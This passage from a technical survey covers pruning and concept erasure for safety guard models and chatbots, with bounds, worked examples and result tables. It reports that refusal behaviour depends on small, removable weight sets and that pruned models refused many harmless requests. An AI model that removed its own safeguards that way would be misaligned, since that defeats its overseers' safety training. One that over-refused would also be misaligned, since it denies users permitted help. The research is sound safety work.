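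With 90% agreement, the base rates are 0.1 and 0.9, so the two groups' error rates sum to at least 0.8. The groups are equally large, so the average error is at least 40% and the best possible accuracy is 60%. With 60% agreement, the base rates are 0.4 and 0.6, and the best possible accuracy is 90%.

A representation Z with three values reaches these limits. For 90% agreement, let Z be "harmful" for 10% of each group, "harmless" for another 10% and "unsure" for the remaining 80%, with the first two values always correct. Z has the same distribution in both groups, so it reveals nothing about the phrase. A classifier using Z gets the 20% of clear cases right and half of the others, for 60% accuracy. Z carries 0.2 bits about harm. No other Z that reveals nothing about the phrase can carry more, because the best guess is wrong at least 40% of the time, and the uncertainty left about a yes-or-no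 feature, in bits, is at least twice that error rate.

| Agreement of S and R | Ceiling H(R\|S) | Most that Z can carry about R | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.47 bits | 0.2 bits | 60% |
| 60% | 0.97 bits | 0.8 bits | 90% |

The bound is severe for real guard data. In WildGuardMix, refusals and non-refusals are almost equally common, and 78% of the non-refusals but none of the refusals are labeled "harmful". A guard that flagged both equally often would therefore differ from the labels on at least 39% of the examples.

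If the classifier is allowed to flag the two groups at slightly different rates, the floor on the sum of their error rates falls by exactly that difference. At 90% agreement, allowing a gap of 10 percentage points raises the best possible accuracy from 60% to 65%.

Zhao and Gordon also trained networks to predict from US census data whether a person earned at least $50,000 a year, which was true of 31.0% of the men and 11.3% of the women. They trained a second network to predict gender from the first network's last hidden layer, and also trained the first to make those predictions fail. The last column below is the base-rate difference of 0.197 minus the measured gap.

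| Weight on hiding gender | Overall error | Sum of group errors | Gap in positive predictions | Floor on the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.7% | 0.275 | 0.189 | 0.008 |
| 5 | 16.6% | 0.295 | 0.032 | 0.165 |
| 50 | 20.1% | 0.360 | 0.028 | 0.169 |

The errors grew as the gap shrank, as the theory predicts, but they stayed far above the theoretical minimum. Closing most of the gap lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. The last step lowered it by another 3.5 points but hardly narrowed the gap, so that loss came from the training method and is not explained by the theorem.

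### What the edit can see

The three-valued representation requires access to both features, because it treats a harmful reply with a refusal phrase differently from one without. An edit that uses only R does worse. Suppose Z is 1 with probability a for harmful replies and b for harmless ones. Then Z is 1 for a share 0.9a + 0.1b of the replies without a phrase and 0.1a + 0.9b of the replies with one. These shares are equal only if a = b, and then Z doesn't depend on harm. Asoodeh, Alajaji and Linder (2015) proved this for any two dependent yes-or-no variables in *Notes on Information-Theoretic Privacy*. An engineer therefore can't make a single yes-or-no verdict independent of the phrase by editing the verdict afterwards without making it useless.

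Rassouli and Gündüz (2017) show in *On Perfect Privacy and Maximal Correlation* that an edit that sees only R can keep some information about R exactly when the columns of the table of probabilities P(S|R) are linearly dependent. This is always true if R has more values than S. They use linear programming to find the largest amount that can be kept. In their example, R has four values and 1.75 bits of entropy, and S has two values. The ceiling H(R|S), calculated from their table of probabilities, is 1.62 bits, but the best edit keeps about 0.9 bits.

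They also consider features R and S that vary continuously and have a joint normal distribution. If the two are correlated, an edit that has access only to R must remove all information about R to make its output independent of S, while an edit that has access to both can keep some. For example, if both have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.8, then R − 0.8S is independent of S and still has a correlation of 0.6 with R. This favours editing a layer in which the network still represents the two features separately.

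### The independence a guard needs

All of these losses come from requiring Z to be independent of S across all replies, which is called marginal independence. Conditional independence avoids them by requiring only that Z be independent of S among replies with the same value of R. In other words, once we know whether a reply is harmful, Z must give no further information about the refusal phrase.

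A representation Z that consists only of R meets this requirement. Z is always 1 for harmful replies and always 0 for harmless ones, so it cannot vary with the phrase within either group. It keeps all the information about harm, however strong the correlation. But it fails marginal independence, because at 90% agreement a correct verdict predicts whether the reply contains a refusal phrase with 90% accuracy.

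That guess is harmless in a guard. The engineer wants to stop the phrase from changing the verdict on a harmful reply, not to stop people from inferring that harmful replies seldom contain apologies. This kind of safety application needs conditional independence. Marginal independence suits privacy, where nobody should be able to recover S at all. LEACE enforces a linear version of marginal independence.

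For yes-or-no verdicts, conditional independence is the fairness criterion called equalized odds. It requires the guard to catch the same share of harmful replies with the phrase as without it, and to flag the same share of harmless replies in both cases, so a guard that flags nothing also satisfies it.

Chouldechova proved in 2017 that if base rates differ between two groups, an imperfect yes-or-no classifier cannot satisfy equalized odds and also make equally reliable predictions in both, as *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) recounts. Suppose a guard satisfies equalized odds by flagging 90% of harmful replies and 10% of harmless ones, whether or not they contain a refusal phrase. If 90% of replies without the phrase are harmful and 10% of replies with it are, then 99% of the guard's flags are correct for replies without the phrase, but only 50% are correct for replies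 with it. A moderator who reviews flagged refusals would see many false alarms even though the guard no longer uses the phrase.

Conditional independence also depends on the dataset, so it can fail even when a guard doesn't rely on refusal phrases. If harmful replies that contain these phrases tend to be milder, a guard that detects mild harm less reliably will miss more of them. Inserting the phrase into a fixed reply, as in the definition of selective removal, avoids this confound.

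### Erasing a concept without choosing a task

*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) keeps the marginal demand but asks a broader question. It asks how much of the whole original representation X can survive, not just one retained feature. The argument for the ceiling is the same as before, with X in place of R:

I(Z; X) ≤ H(X|S)

The paper assumes that the edit takes only X as input, that X, Z and S each have finitely many possible values, that X has more possible values than S, and that no value of X occurs both with and without the concept. The last assumption means that X determines S, so H(X|S) = H(X) − H(S), and erasing a balanced yes-or-no concept loses at least 1 bit of the information in X.

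When an edit removes one bit of information, it matters which bit is lost. Suppose a layer produces four activation vectors equally often, and S is 0 for x₁ and x₂ and 1 for x₃ and x₄. An edit that maps x₁ and x₃ to one output and x₂ and x₄ to another hides S completely and keeps 1 of the original 2 bits, which is the maximum possible. Now suppose that x₁ and x₄ come from harmful requests and the others from harmless ones. Each output then combines one harmful and one harmless case, so the output no longer shows whether a request was harmful. Merging x₁ with x₄ and x₂ with x₃ would also have hidden S, but it would have fully preserved the information about harm. Both edits keep the maximum amount of information, so reaching that maximum does not guarantee that a particular safety-relevant feature survives.

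An edit can reach the ceiling if the groups have the same list of probabilities, in any order, because it can then match each vector in one group with an equally likely vector in the other. The researchers hypothesise that this condition is also necessary. If the lists differ, perfect erasure is still possible, but some vectors within a group must share an output, which loses more information. Finding the best matching is computationally hard, so the researchers use an approximation.

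On synthetic data, the paper's method erased the concept and reached the upper limit on retained information when the groups had matching distributions, but fell short of that limit when the distributions differed. LEACE kept more information but left much of the concept detectable, while two nonlinear methods erased the concept but also lost most of the other information.

The test closest to safety used OpenAI text embeddings of online comments. After the researchers erased information about religion, a model could still predict toxicity with little extra error, and its scores depended less on religion. Religion is a potentially spurious feature here and toxicity is a safety-relevant one, but the test did not involve compression. The researchers had to estimate the distributions of real embeddings from samples, so the guarantee of perfect erasure no longer strictly applies. The edit also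 works by looking up a new vector for each old one, which pruning cannot generally reproduce.

### A bound for image generators

Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026), in *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, propose a limit on removing concepts from diffusion models, which generate images from text prompts by gradually removing noise. If a developer makes such a model unable to draw horses, its donkeys often get worse too. According to their theorem, this damage is at least

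γ ≥ κ(1 − ε) / L

- ε is the largest probability, over all prompts, that the edited model still draws the target.
- γ limits the average distance by which the edit moves activations on prompts for other concepts, at one chosen layer and step of the noise removal.
- κ is the share of the target's region of activation space that overlaps with the regions of other concepts, after one widens every region by a fixed radius.
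- L is the largest change in the probability of drawing a concept for each unit of distance in activation space.

The proof begins with prompts that produce a horse. The edit has to lower the probability of a horse from 1 to at most ε, so it must move the activations of these prompts by at least (1 − ε)/L. If a share κ of the prompts for other concepts falls in the overlap and moves equally far, the average movement across the prompts for other concepts is at least κ(1 − ε)/L. Wang and colleagues estimate κ = 0.81 and L = 0.174 for horses, so with ε = 0.05 this minimum is 4.4 units.

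They tested the assumption behind L by varying prompts and comparing the resulting activations and images. The slope was at most 0.174 for every pair, but all the pairs came from the unedited model, whereas the proof compares the unedited model with the edited one. They also measured how far six methods moved activations when erasing horses. All six moved the activations for related animals further than those for castles and cars.

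Two other steps are weaker. First, κ is the share of the target's region that overlaps with other concepts, but the proof requires the share of the other concepts' prompts that fall in that overlap. For dogs, the estimate of κ is 0.89. Only 10 of the 64 other concepts in the test vocabulary are dog-like animals, so if only these overlap with dogs, at most 16% of the other prompts can fall in the overlap. Wang and colleagues state this assumption in the proof but do not test it.

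The second problem is more basic. Donkey prompts produce no horses, so erasing horses does not by itself require changing their activations. The proof assumes the edit changes them anyway, by continuity, because they lie near the activations of horse prompts. But if one prompt always produces a horse and another never does, the definition of L puts their activations at least 1/L apart, which is at least as far as the edit has to move those of the horse prompts. An edit could therefore give every horse prompt the activations of a donkey prompt and leave the donkey prompts unchanged. This would satisfy both main assumptions and remove all horses without damaging donkeys. The formula is better read as a prediction about edits that disturb a whole region of activation space than as a limit on every possible edit.

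The experiments are informative whether or not the proof holds. Wang and colleagues tested thirteen methods on Stable Diffusion v1.4 with five targets: dogs, bears, horses, cats and castles. Direct prompts name the target, while indirect prompts only suggest it, as "a jockey at a racetrack" suggests a horse. Neighbour preservation is the edited model's accuracy on related concepts relative to the unedited model's. The table shows six of the methods.

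| Method | Kind of edit | Erased on direct prompts | Returned on indirect prompts | Neighbours preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | Formula applied to weights | 80.6% | 10.5% | 88.6% |
| SEOT | Changed prompt embedding | 82.6% | 24.5% | 85.1% |
| AdvUnlearn | Fine-tuning against adversarial prompts | 98.5% | 9.0% | 71.5% |
| RECE | Formula applied to weights | 99.4% | 3.0% | 56.1% |
| SLD | Guidance during generation | 99.6% | 0.5% | 58.8% |
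| STEREO | Fine-tuning against adversarial prompts | 99.8% | 3.5% | 18.0% |

None of the thirteen methods both erased more than 90% of the targets on direct prompts and preserved more than 80% of the neighbours. TRUST, which fine-tunes selected neurons, came closest, erasing 94.2% of the targets and preserving 76.4% of the neighbours. But much of the damage to neighbours was avoidable, since the target returned less often with SLD than with STEREO, and SLD preserved more than three times as many neighbours.

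The evidence that damage increases with overlap is mixed. STEREO preserved 32% of the neighbours of castles, the least entangled target, and 2% of those of dogs, the most entangled. The other three targets fell between them in the predicted order. On five further targets, neighbour preservation averaged over four methods fell only from 65.0% to 58.8% as the estimate of κ rose from 0.37 to 0.83. The estimate also depends on when it is measured. For castles, it was 0.27 halfway through the noise removal and 0.77 at an earlier step.

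The theorem does not carry over directly to classifiers. An engineer can change a guard's last layer, and therefore its verdict, without changing the activations in any earlier layer. If the chosen layer is an earlier one, no finite L describes the edit, and the theorem gives no bound. The goal is also different. The theorem requires the target never to appear in the output, but a guard's refusal verdict still has to depend on refusal phrases.

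Language models that must never produce some kind of content are a closer match. Wybitul and colleagues found that unlearning caused less collateral damage in less entangled language models, which fits the general prediction. But nobody has established the bound for such models, and Wang and colleagues' image experiments did not test compression, harmful content or any other safety-relevant feature.

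### When the features never come apart

Under conditional independence, the correlation between S and R does no harm in theory, but an engineer still has to find the weights that carry S. If S and R are always present or absent together in the calibration data, the engineer can't use that data to tell which weights carry S and which carry R.

Suppose a guard computes a harm verdict of 0.5S + 0.5R, with each feature on its own input, and flags a reply when the verdict exceeds 0.4. If S always equals R in the calibration data, the two inputs have equal norms, so Wanda gives both weights the same score. The gradients are also equal, so SNIP does too. Deleting either weight leaves every decision to flag a calibration reply unchanged. However, on a harmful reply with a refusal phrase, R is 1 and S is 0. The guard gives 0.5 and flags the reply if it kept the weight on R, and gives 0 and misses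 it if it kept the weight on S.

No score can identify the spurious feature from the calibration data, because swapping the names S and R leaves those data unchanged. If the two weights had different sizes, their scores would differ, but that still wouldn't show which feature is spurious. That information has to come from outside the calibration data, for example from inputs where the features differ.

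A few examples in which a spurious feature and a safety-relevant one differ can distinguish them in principle, but the result is uncertain. With 128 calibration examples, the number Sun and colleagues used for Wanda, the features differ in about 13 examples if they agree in 90% of them, and in about one if they agree in 99%.

Which exceptions the data contains also matters. WildGuardMix has harmless replies without refusal phrases, but no harmful replies with them. If the effects of harm and refusal phrases on the verdict add up, the three combinations that occur are enough to estimate both. If a refusal phrase instead cancels the evidence of harm, that effect appears only in the missing combination.

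Counterfactual pairs supply that combination. An engineer takes a harmful reply and makes a second version that differs only in a refusal phrase, keeping the label "harmful". In the example above, the input for S changes between the two versions and the input for R does not. Multiplying each weight by the size of the change in its input would give the weight on S a positive score and the weight on R zero. Pairs that differ only in harmful content would give the weight on R a positive score and the weight on S zero.

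To build such pairs, someone has to name the suspected shortcut beforehand, write or generate harmful text, and check that inserting the shortcut did not change whether the reply is harmful. The inserted phrase also changes the reply's length and may read unnaturally, so the scores could pick out weights that respond to those differences instead of the shortcut.

Rebalancing weights the existing examples so that all four combinations of S and R count equally. This makes the base rates equal, so the floor on errors falls to zero. A correct verdict is independent of S in the balanced data and so meets the marginal demand there, even though it will still be correlated with S in ordinary use. Zhao and Gordon suggest weighting examples to balance base rates for future work.

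The rarest combination of labels limits how well the data can be balanced. GR-Train has 114 harmful refusals, so making the four groups equal in size would leave only 456 of its 43,074 examples. Weighting all the examples instead would make each harmful refusal count as much as 180 harmful non-refusals, so a few wrong labels among the 114 could change which model weights the engineer deletes. Weighting can't help with WildGuardMix, because it has no harmful refusals.

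## Choosing which weights to prune

If an engineer has examples that separate a spurious feature from a safety-relevant one, they can use them to choose which weights to delete. The basic method scores every weight twice, once on the behaviour to remove and once on the behaviour to keep, and deletes the weights that matter only for the first. Wei and colleagues used it in 2024 to study refusals, and Orgad and colleagues adapted it in 2026 to remove a model's ability to write harmful answers.

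### Subtracting one set of weights from another

The method has six steps:

1. Collect target examples, which pair inputs with the output that should become less likely, and preservation examples, which pair inputs with outputs that should stay the same.
2. Score every weight on both sets of examples.
3. Take the share q of weights with the highest target scores.
4. Take the share p of weights with the highest preservation scores, and remove them from the first set.
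5. Set the weights that are left to zero.
6. Try other values of p and q, and choose between the results on held-out examples.

In symbols, the engineer prunes

S(p, q) = S_target(q) − S_preservation(p)

where the minus sign means "without the members of". For the guard that relies on refusal phrases, the target examples would be harmful replies with such a phrase, each paired with the mistaken verdict "unharmful". The preservation examples would include harmful replies without the phrase, paired with the verdict "harmful".

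Orgad and colleagues use SNIP for both scores but keep the sign only for the target score. The target score below is the estimated rise in loss on the mistaken verdicts from deleting a weight, so a weight with a high score supports the shortcut. The preservation score ignores the sign in order to protect every weight that matters for ordinary behaviour. The last two columns show two networks with the same target scores.

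| Weight | Target score | Preservation score, little overlap | Preservation score, much overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 6 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| 7 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 8 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 9 | −0.10 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 10 | −0.40 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

With q at 30% and p at 40%, the target set is weights 1, 2 and 3. In the network with little overlap, the protected set is weights 3 to 6, so the engineer deletes weights 1 and 2. This raises the loss on the mistaken verdicts by an estimated 1.60, compared with 2.56 for deleting every weight with a positive score. It puts only 0.15 of the total preservation score of 3.03 at risk.

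In the network with much overlap, no pair of cut-offs removes much of the shortcut without risking much of the preservation score. At the initial cut-offs, the protected set is weights 1 to 4, and subtracting it leaves nothing to prune. Raising q to 60% allows weights 5 and 6 to be pruned, but together they contribute only 0.15 to the shortcut. Lowering p to 10% allows weights 2 and 3 to be pruned. They contribute 1.30, but pruning them puts 1.20 of the preservation score at risk.

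Weight 10 shows why the sign matters. It works against the shortcut, so deleting it would make the mistaken verdict more likely. An unsigned target score would rank it fourth, and with q at 40% the engineer would delete it, losing 0.40 of the 1.60 gained.

The subtraction is essential in practice. When Wei and colleagues skipped it and deleted the weights that scored highest on refusals, average accuracy on six general tasks fell from 58% to about 35%. With the subtraction, accuracy stayed above 50%.

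They also applied the idea to directions instead of single weights. If Πᵗ projects a layer's output onto the directions that matter most for the target, and Πᵖ does the same for preservation, the edited weight matrix is

W′ = W − (I − Πᵖ)ΠᵗW

This removes the part of the target's output that is orthogonal to the preserved directions. Like the earlier projections, it leaves few weights at zero.

### Choosing the cut-offs

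Each score estimates the effect of deleting a single weight, using an approximation that assumes small changes. Adding up the scores can therefore give an inaccurate estimate of the effect of deleting thousands of weights together, which is one reason to choose p and q on held-out data.

Orgad and colleagues scored the weights on 412 harmful requests with harmful answers and 412 ordinary instructions with ordinary answers, and kept 100 harmful requests for validation. They measured harmfulness with an automated score from 0, for a refusal or a harmless answer, to 1, for a fully compliant and useful one. Among the settings that brought the average score below 0.1, they chose the one with the highest accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. If no setting did, they chose the least harmful one that reduced TriviaQA accuracy by at most a tenth.

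This rule resembles the two conditions for selective removal, but TriviaQA cannot show whether a particular safety-relevant feature survived pruning. An engineer working on a guard model would need to replace TriviaQA with a test of harm detection.

Chatbots normally receive text with markers that show whose turn it is. The method worked much better when Orgad and colleagues left these markers out of the scoring examples. They suspect that the markers led the scoring to pick out weights that process the format.

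No scoring rule can repair examples in which the two features always occur together.

### Pruning aimed at shortcuts

Methods for pruning shortcuts differ mainly in how much an engineer has to know about the shortcut beforehand.

The method that Hatefi, Dreyer and colleagues (2025) describe in *Attribution-guided Pruning for Compression, Circuit Discovery, and Targeted Correction in LLMs* requires examples of the unwanted behaviour itself. They use layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces an output backward through the network and scores each part by its contribution. The same scores can be used to compress the model, by deleting parts that matter little, or to correct it, by deleting parts that matter for an unwanted behaviour. Their correction experiments targeted behaviours including toxic output, which they class as spurious. To correct a guard this way, an engineer would have to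 identify refusal phrases as the problem and collect examples of the errors they cause.

*Training Debiased Subnetworks with Contrastive Weight Pruning* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that needs no labels for the spurious attribute. The method looks for training examples that contradict the shortcut and gives them extra weight while learning which connections to keep. It still needs such examples in the training data, and WildGuardMix contains no harmful refusals, the most important counterexamples for a guard model.

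In *Preemptively Pruning Clever-Hans Strategies in Deep Neural Networks*, Linhardt, Müller and Montavon (2023) assume that the user doesn't know the shortcut. The user checks explanations of the network's decisions on a set of examples and finds nothing wrong. The method then weakens whatever the network does not use on those examples, in case it includes a shortcut that would appear later.

This method is attractive when nobody has found the shortcut yet, but it cannot distinguish an unused shortcut from an unused safety-relevant feature. If the approved examples contain no requests about a rare kind of weapon, the features that recognise such requests could be weakened along with the shortcuts. The approved examples therefore have to cover every safety-relevant feature the engineer wants to keep.

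Jin, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe a related method for noisy data in *Machine Unlearning for Robust DNNs*. They sort the training examples into clean and noisy ones by how the network uses each input, prune the neurons most sensitive to the noisy examples, and retrain on the clean ones. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, with some of the labels corrupted, they report accuracy about 10 percentage points higher than with ordinary retraining. The method probably wouldn't find a shortcut, because a shortcut makes examples look unusually consistent, rather than inconsistent as wrong labels do, so examples that fit it could easily end up in the clean group.

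### Pruning the ability to write harmful answers

The strongest results for selective pruning in language models concern a safety target. Orgad and colleagues used a method they call Behavior-Targeted Attribution and Pruning (B-TAP) to delete at most 0.001% of the weights in three chatbots, then tested the chatbots with attacks meant to elicit harmful answers. The table shows two of the three chatbots. Its safety measurements, except those in the last row, come from tests designed to get past refusals.

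| Measure | Llama-3.1-8B, intact | Llama-3.1-8B, pruned | Qwen2.5-14B, intact | Qwen2.5-14B, pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness score | 0.55 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 68% | 64% | 69% | 65% |
| Average on reasoning tasks | 63% | 58% | 66% | 62% |
| Harmless requests called harmful | 2% | 32% | 0% | 8% |
| Refusals to explain why a request is harmful | 50% | 100% | 1% | 99% |

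The first three rows support the claim that pruning has a large effect with limited drawbacks. The last two are less encouraging for using such a model as a guard. The pruned models still recognised harmful requests, but Llama also misclassified nearly a third of the harmless ones as harmful, and both models refused almost every request to explain a danger.

The pruned models also became more cautious about other subjects. Orgad and colleagues wrote harmless questions about financial advice, a topic on which developers train chatbots to refuse some requests. Llama refused 2.3% of them before pruning and 70.1% afterwards. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen model still answered most of them, but it apologised first in 73% of cases, which it never did before pruning. This over-refusal suggests that pruning strengthened a spurious cue while reducing harmful output.

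Two controls show that the choice of weights matters. Deleting random weights of similar size from the same parts of the network changed neither harmfulness nor general ability. Deleting the next-ranked weights instead of the selected ones reduced harmfulness less, especially in the Qwen models.

Orgad and colleagues ran a third control to test whether any ability can be removed this selectively. They selected weights for factual recall, using TriviaQA answers as the target, and pruned those instead. In all three models, the ability to write harmful answers declined roughly in proportion to factual accuracy. They conclude that separability depends on the ability and is not an automatic result of the method.

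That conclusion is probably right, but the control supports it less than it appears to. A harmful answer needs facts to be useful, so damaging factual recall would reduce harmfulness even if the two abilities used different weights. Answering trivia doesn't require skill at writing harmful instructions, so the dependence may simply run one way. Pruning a second narrow behaviour, such as writing poems, would be a better comparison.

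Harm detection, the ability a guard model most needs, was hard to isolate in Llama. As Orgad and colleagues pruned more of the weights selected for it, harm detection, factual accuracy and coherence collapsed together. In Qwen, they could remove harm detection with little loss of factual accuracy, but the average score on reasoning tasks fell from 66% to 51%. An engineer therefore can't assume that pruning the rest of a network will leave harm detection intact.

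### Alignment training and separability

Pruning worked better on models that developers had trained to behave safely. The table gives the largest reduction in harmfulness score that Orgad and colleagues achieved while losing at most 10 points of TriviaQA accuracy. For the last column, they also prevented the model from refusing, to test whether pruning did more than encourage refusals.

| Model and stage of training | Free to refuse | Prevented from refusing |
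|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, pretrained | 57.2% | not tested |
| Llama-3.1-8B, aligned | 94.9% | 97.0% |
| Mistral-7B, pretrained | 18.3% | not tested |
| Mistral-7B, trained on instructions | 90.4% | 39.7% |
| OLMo-3-7B, pretrained | 47.1% | not tested |
| OLMo-3-7B, fine-tuned on example answers | 82.4% | 38.5% |
| OLMo-3-7B, then trained on preferred answers | 98.0% | 94.1% |

Mistral's instruction training included no explicit safety training. Pruning appeared to work well on it, but most of the effect disappeared when the model could not refuse. The same happened with OLMo after fine-tuning on example answers. Pruning affected the ability itself only after the next stage, in which OLMo was trained to prefer good answers over bad ones.

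The pretrained Qwen models are an exception, since pruning cut their harmfulness by over 95%. But they refused 40% to 48% of the harmful requests before pruning, which suggests that their pretraining data included examples of refusals. Orgad and colleagues also caution that later OLMo stages involve more training of every kind, so only a controlled experiment could show that alignment is the cause.

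Separability also depended on model size. In the Qwen family, the harmful ability was inseparable at 1.5 billion parameters, separable with considerable side effects at 7 billion, and most separable at 14 and 32 billion. This is a bad sign for small guards such as Meta's phone-sized one, which has about 1 billion parameters. However, guards do a different job from chatbots, and the study didn't test any.

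These findings also limit what we can conclude about shortcuts from the results. Safety training uses thousands of examples to teach a model to treat harmful answers differently from other answers. Ordinary guard training does not similarly teach a model to separate refusal phrases from evidence about harm, so a shortcut may be closer to the high-overlap case.

### Unsafe tickets

Si, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pruning Unsafe Tickets*, delete far more weights, about 3% of the network, and need no gradients. The term "tickets" comes from the lottery ticket hypothesis, the hypothesis that a large network contains small subnetworks that can do much of what the full network does. Si, Li and colleagues suppose that a chatbot contains "unsafe tickets" left over from pretraining.

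They ask the model many questions, sort its answers into safe and unsafe ones with a guard model, and compute a Wanda score for each weight on both groups. They count only activations from the answer, not from the question. The importance of a weight is then

I = (Wanda score on unsafe answers) / (Wanda score on safe answers + ε)

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero.

Unlike a set difference, a ratio of two Wanda scores almost cancels the weight's magnitude, because both scores contain it. If an input has a norm of 6 on unsafe answers and 3 on safe ones, a weight of 0.1 and a weight of 0.9 on that input both score about 2. The method therefore mostly selects inputs, with all the weights attached to them, instead of individual connections. This makes it less precise than B-TAP, which can delete one connection from a neuron and keep the others.

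Si and colleagues score the parts of the network, delete 10% of the weights in a high-scoring part, and repeat. Their best version follows several sequences of deletions at once and keeps those that make unsafe answers less likely and safe ones no less likely. Pruning 3% of the weights throughout the network in a single pass was much worse, leaving 11.2% of answers unsafe and cutting the quality score from 8.07 to 2.70 out of 10.

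The results of the best version, with over-refusal measured as the share of harmless requests refused, were:

| Model | Unsafe answers | Over-refusal | Quality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 22.8% → 1.17% | 22.7% → 46.0% | 8.07 → 7.13 |
| Mistral-7B, stored in 8 bits | 20.7% → 3.83% | 21.0% → 41.0% | 8.13 → 7.13 |
| Mistral-Nemo (12 billion parameters) | 24.2% → 4.33% | 17.7% → 25.3% | 8.78 → 7.67 |
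| Mistral-Small (about 22 billion) | 15.8% → 3.83% | 16.3% → 24.3% | 8.90 → 8.06 |
| LLaVA (images and text) | 17.1% → 1.96% | 17.0% → 26.3% | 7.88 → 6.45 |

In every model, pruning steeply reduced unsafe answers but increased over-refusal, which doubled on Mistral-7B. A prompt that told the model to put safety first eliminated unsafe answers but raised over-refusal to 59.7%, so pruning gave a better compromise.

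The second row is the most relevant to compression because the model had already been quantized before pruning. Pruning still worked, but it left about three times as many unsafe answers as in the original model. The test did not target a spurious feature, but the rise in over-refusal suggests that the model came to rely more on one.

### Sparse or spread out

Researchers disagree about how concentrated safety behaviour is. In 2024, Wei and colleagues identified the weights critical for refusals in Llama 2 chat models, excluded those needed for general tasks, and found that the remainder made up about 3% of the models' weights. Removing these weights eliminates the safe behaviour but preserves most general ability. They saw this sparsity as a reason safety training is brittle.

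B-TAP targets a different behaviour, writing harmful answers, and its set is about 3,000 times smaller. However, in the earlier test on a vision-language model, pruning the 30 components most important for refusal did no more damage than pruning 30 random ones.

Part of the disagreement comes from counting different things, since a set of weights can be small and still be spread over the whole network. If the 80,000 weights that B-TAP deleted from an 8-billion-parameter model were divided equally among its 224 main weight matrices, each would lose about 360, out of millions. Orgad and colleagues tested how widely the selected weights were spread by pruning them in only some of the layers. Refusal depended on a band of five to seven consecutive layers, 11% to 16% of each model. The ability to write harmful answers was spread more widely. Pruning the selected weights in any continuous half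 of the layers in either Qwen model, or any continuous quarter in Llama, failed to reproduce the full effect.

Pruning a fraction of the weights across a whole component by an ordinary importance score removes the least important ones. If refusal in that component depends on a few high-scoring weights, they survive and the component keeps working. So even when this kind of pruning leaves refusal intact, the component may still contain a small set of weights that are critical to it.

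Finding a small set of weights that a behaviour depends on does not show that those weights produce it on their own. Orgad and colleagues claim only that their weights are necessary. A network with nothing but those weights would not produce any text, harmful or otherwise. Wei and colleagues made a similar observation about recognising harmful instructions. More than half of the 1,024 attention heads in a Llama model (the parts that move information between words) contained enough information to tell harmful from harmless instructions with over 95% accuracy. Yet ranking heads by this accuracy was a poor way to find the ones that refusals depended on, which were far fewer.

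It is unclear whether the critical set is unique. Orgad and colleagues compared two sets of refusal weights in Llama, one chosen by their own method and the other, about 2,600 times larger, by the 2024 method. They describe the 0.02% overlap as near zero. If that figure is a Jaccard index, which they use elsewhere, it could not exceed about 0.04% because the sets differ so much in size. An overlap of 0.02% would mean that about half of the smaller set lies inside the larger one. The comparison doesn't show whether the two methods found the same mechanism or different ones.

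Evidence suggests that a behaviour can depend on very few weights, so even a small deletion can damage it. Engineers have to test individual weights, rather than whole components, to find out whether a behaviour is this fragile.

### A few weights or half the network

The edits discussed so far change what a model does but save almost no memory. Deleting half the weights saves much more, though less than half the memory, because the file must also record which weights remain. If this record takes one extra bit per weight, a 16-bit model shrinks to an average of 9 bits per weight, a saving of 44%, while a 4-bit model shrinks to an average of 3, a saving of only 25%.

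Selective pruning deletes the weights that score highest on the target, while compression deletes the weights that score lowest on everything the engineer wants to keep. Compression may therefore not remove the weights that encode the shortcut.

Suppose the engineer has to delete five of the ten weights above and picks those with the lowest preservation scores. In the network with little overlap, these are weights 1, 2, 7, 8 and 10. Deleting them raises the loss on the mistaken verdicts by 1.26, so compression removes much of the shortcut, though less than deleting weights 1 and 2 alone would. In the network with much overlap, they are weights 5, 6, 7, 8 and 10. Deleting them lowers the loss by 0.19, so the smaller guard would rely on refusal phrases slightly more than before. The deleted weights' preservation scores add up to 0.33 in both networks, so a test of ordinary accuracy might not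 show any difference.

Wei and colleagues also tested deleting the weights that mattered *least* for refusals. This made the models slightly more resistant to some attacks, an early sign that compression could improve safety. Average accuracy on general tasks stayed above 50%, whereas deleting only 10% of the weights at random pushed it below that level.

Li, Wang and Duan (2026), in *Safety-Potential Pruning for Enhancing Safety Prompts Against VLM Jailbreaking Without Retraining*, built a compression method on a similar idea. They run a vision-language model on 128 images of things such as guns and blood, once with a safety prompt, which tells the model to refuse harmful content, and once without it. For each input j to a layer they compute how much the prompt increases the activation:

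Sⱼ = ‖Aⱼ with the prompt‖² − ‖Aⱼ without it‖²

Each weight then gets the score

|Wᵢⱼ| · √max(Sⱼ, 0)

and the method deletes the weights with the lowest scores, up to half of the network.

If the squared norm of an input rises from 5 to 9 with the prompt, a weight of 0.5 on that input scores 0.5 · √(9 − 5) = 1. If the squared norm of another input falls from 102 to 100, every weight on that input scores zero, even though the input is large in both cases and ordinary tasks may need it. Unlike the set-difference method, this method has no preservation examples to prevent that.

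Li and colleagues measured the share of harmful requests that received a safe answer, averaged over three benchmarks. All the models in the table had the safety prompt.

| Model | Intact | Magnitude, 50% | Wanda, 50% | Safety-potential, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 (7 billion parameters) | 78.0% | 70.3% | 70.4% | 83.5% |
| InstructBLIP (7 billion) | 86.6% | 87.8% | 94.4% | 96.5% |
| Qwen2-VL (7 billion) | 90.6% | 92.7% | 89.8% | 99.2% |

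The method had the highest average safety score in all three models at 50% sparsity. Its advantage was smaller at 20%, and on Qwen2-VL it scored 91.2%, just below Wanda's 92.0%.

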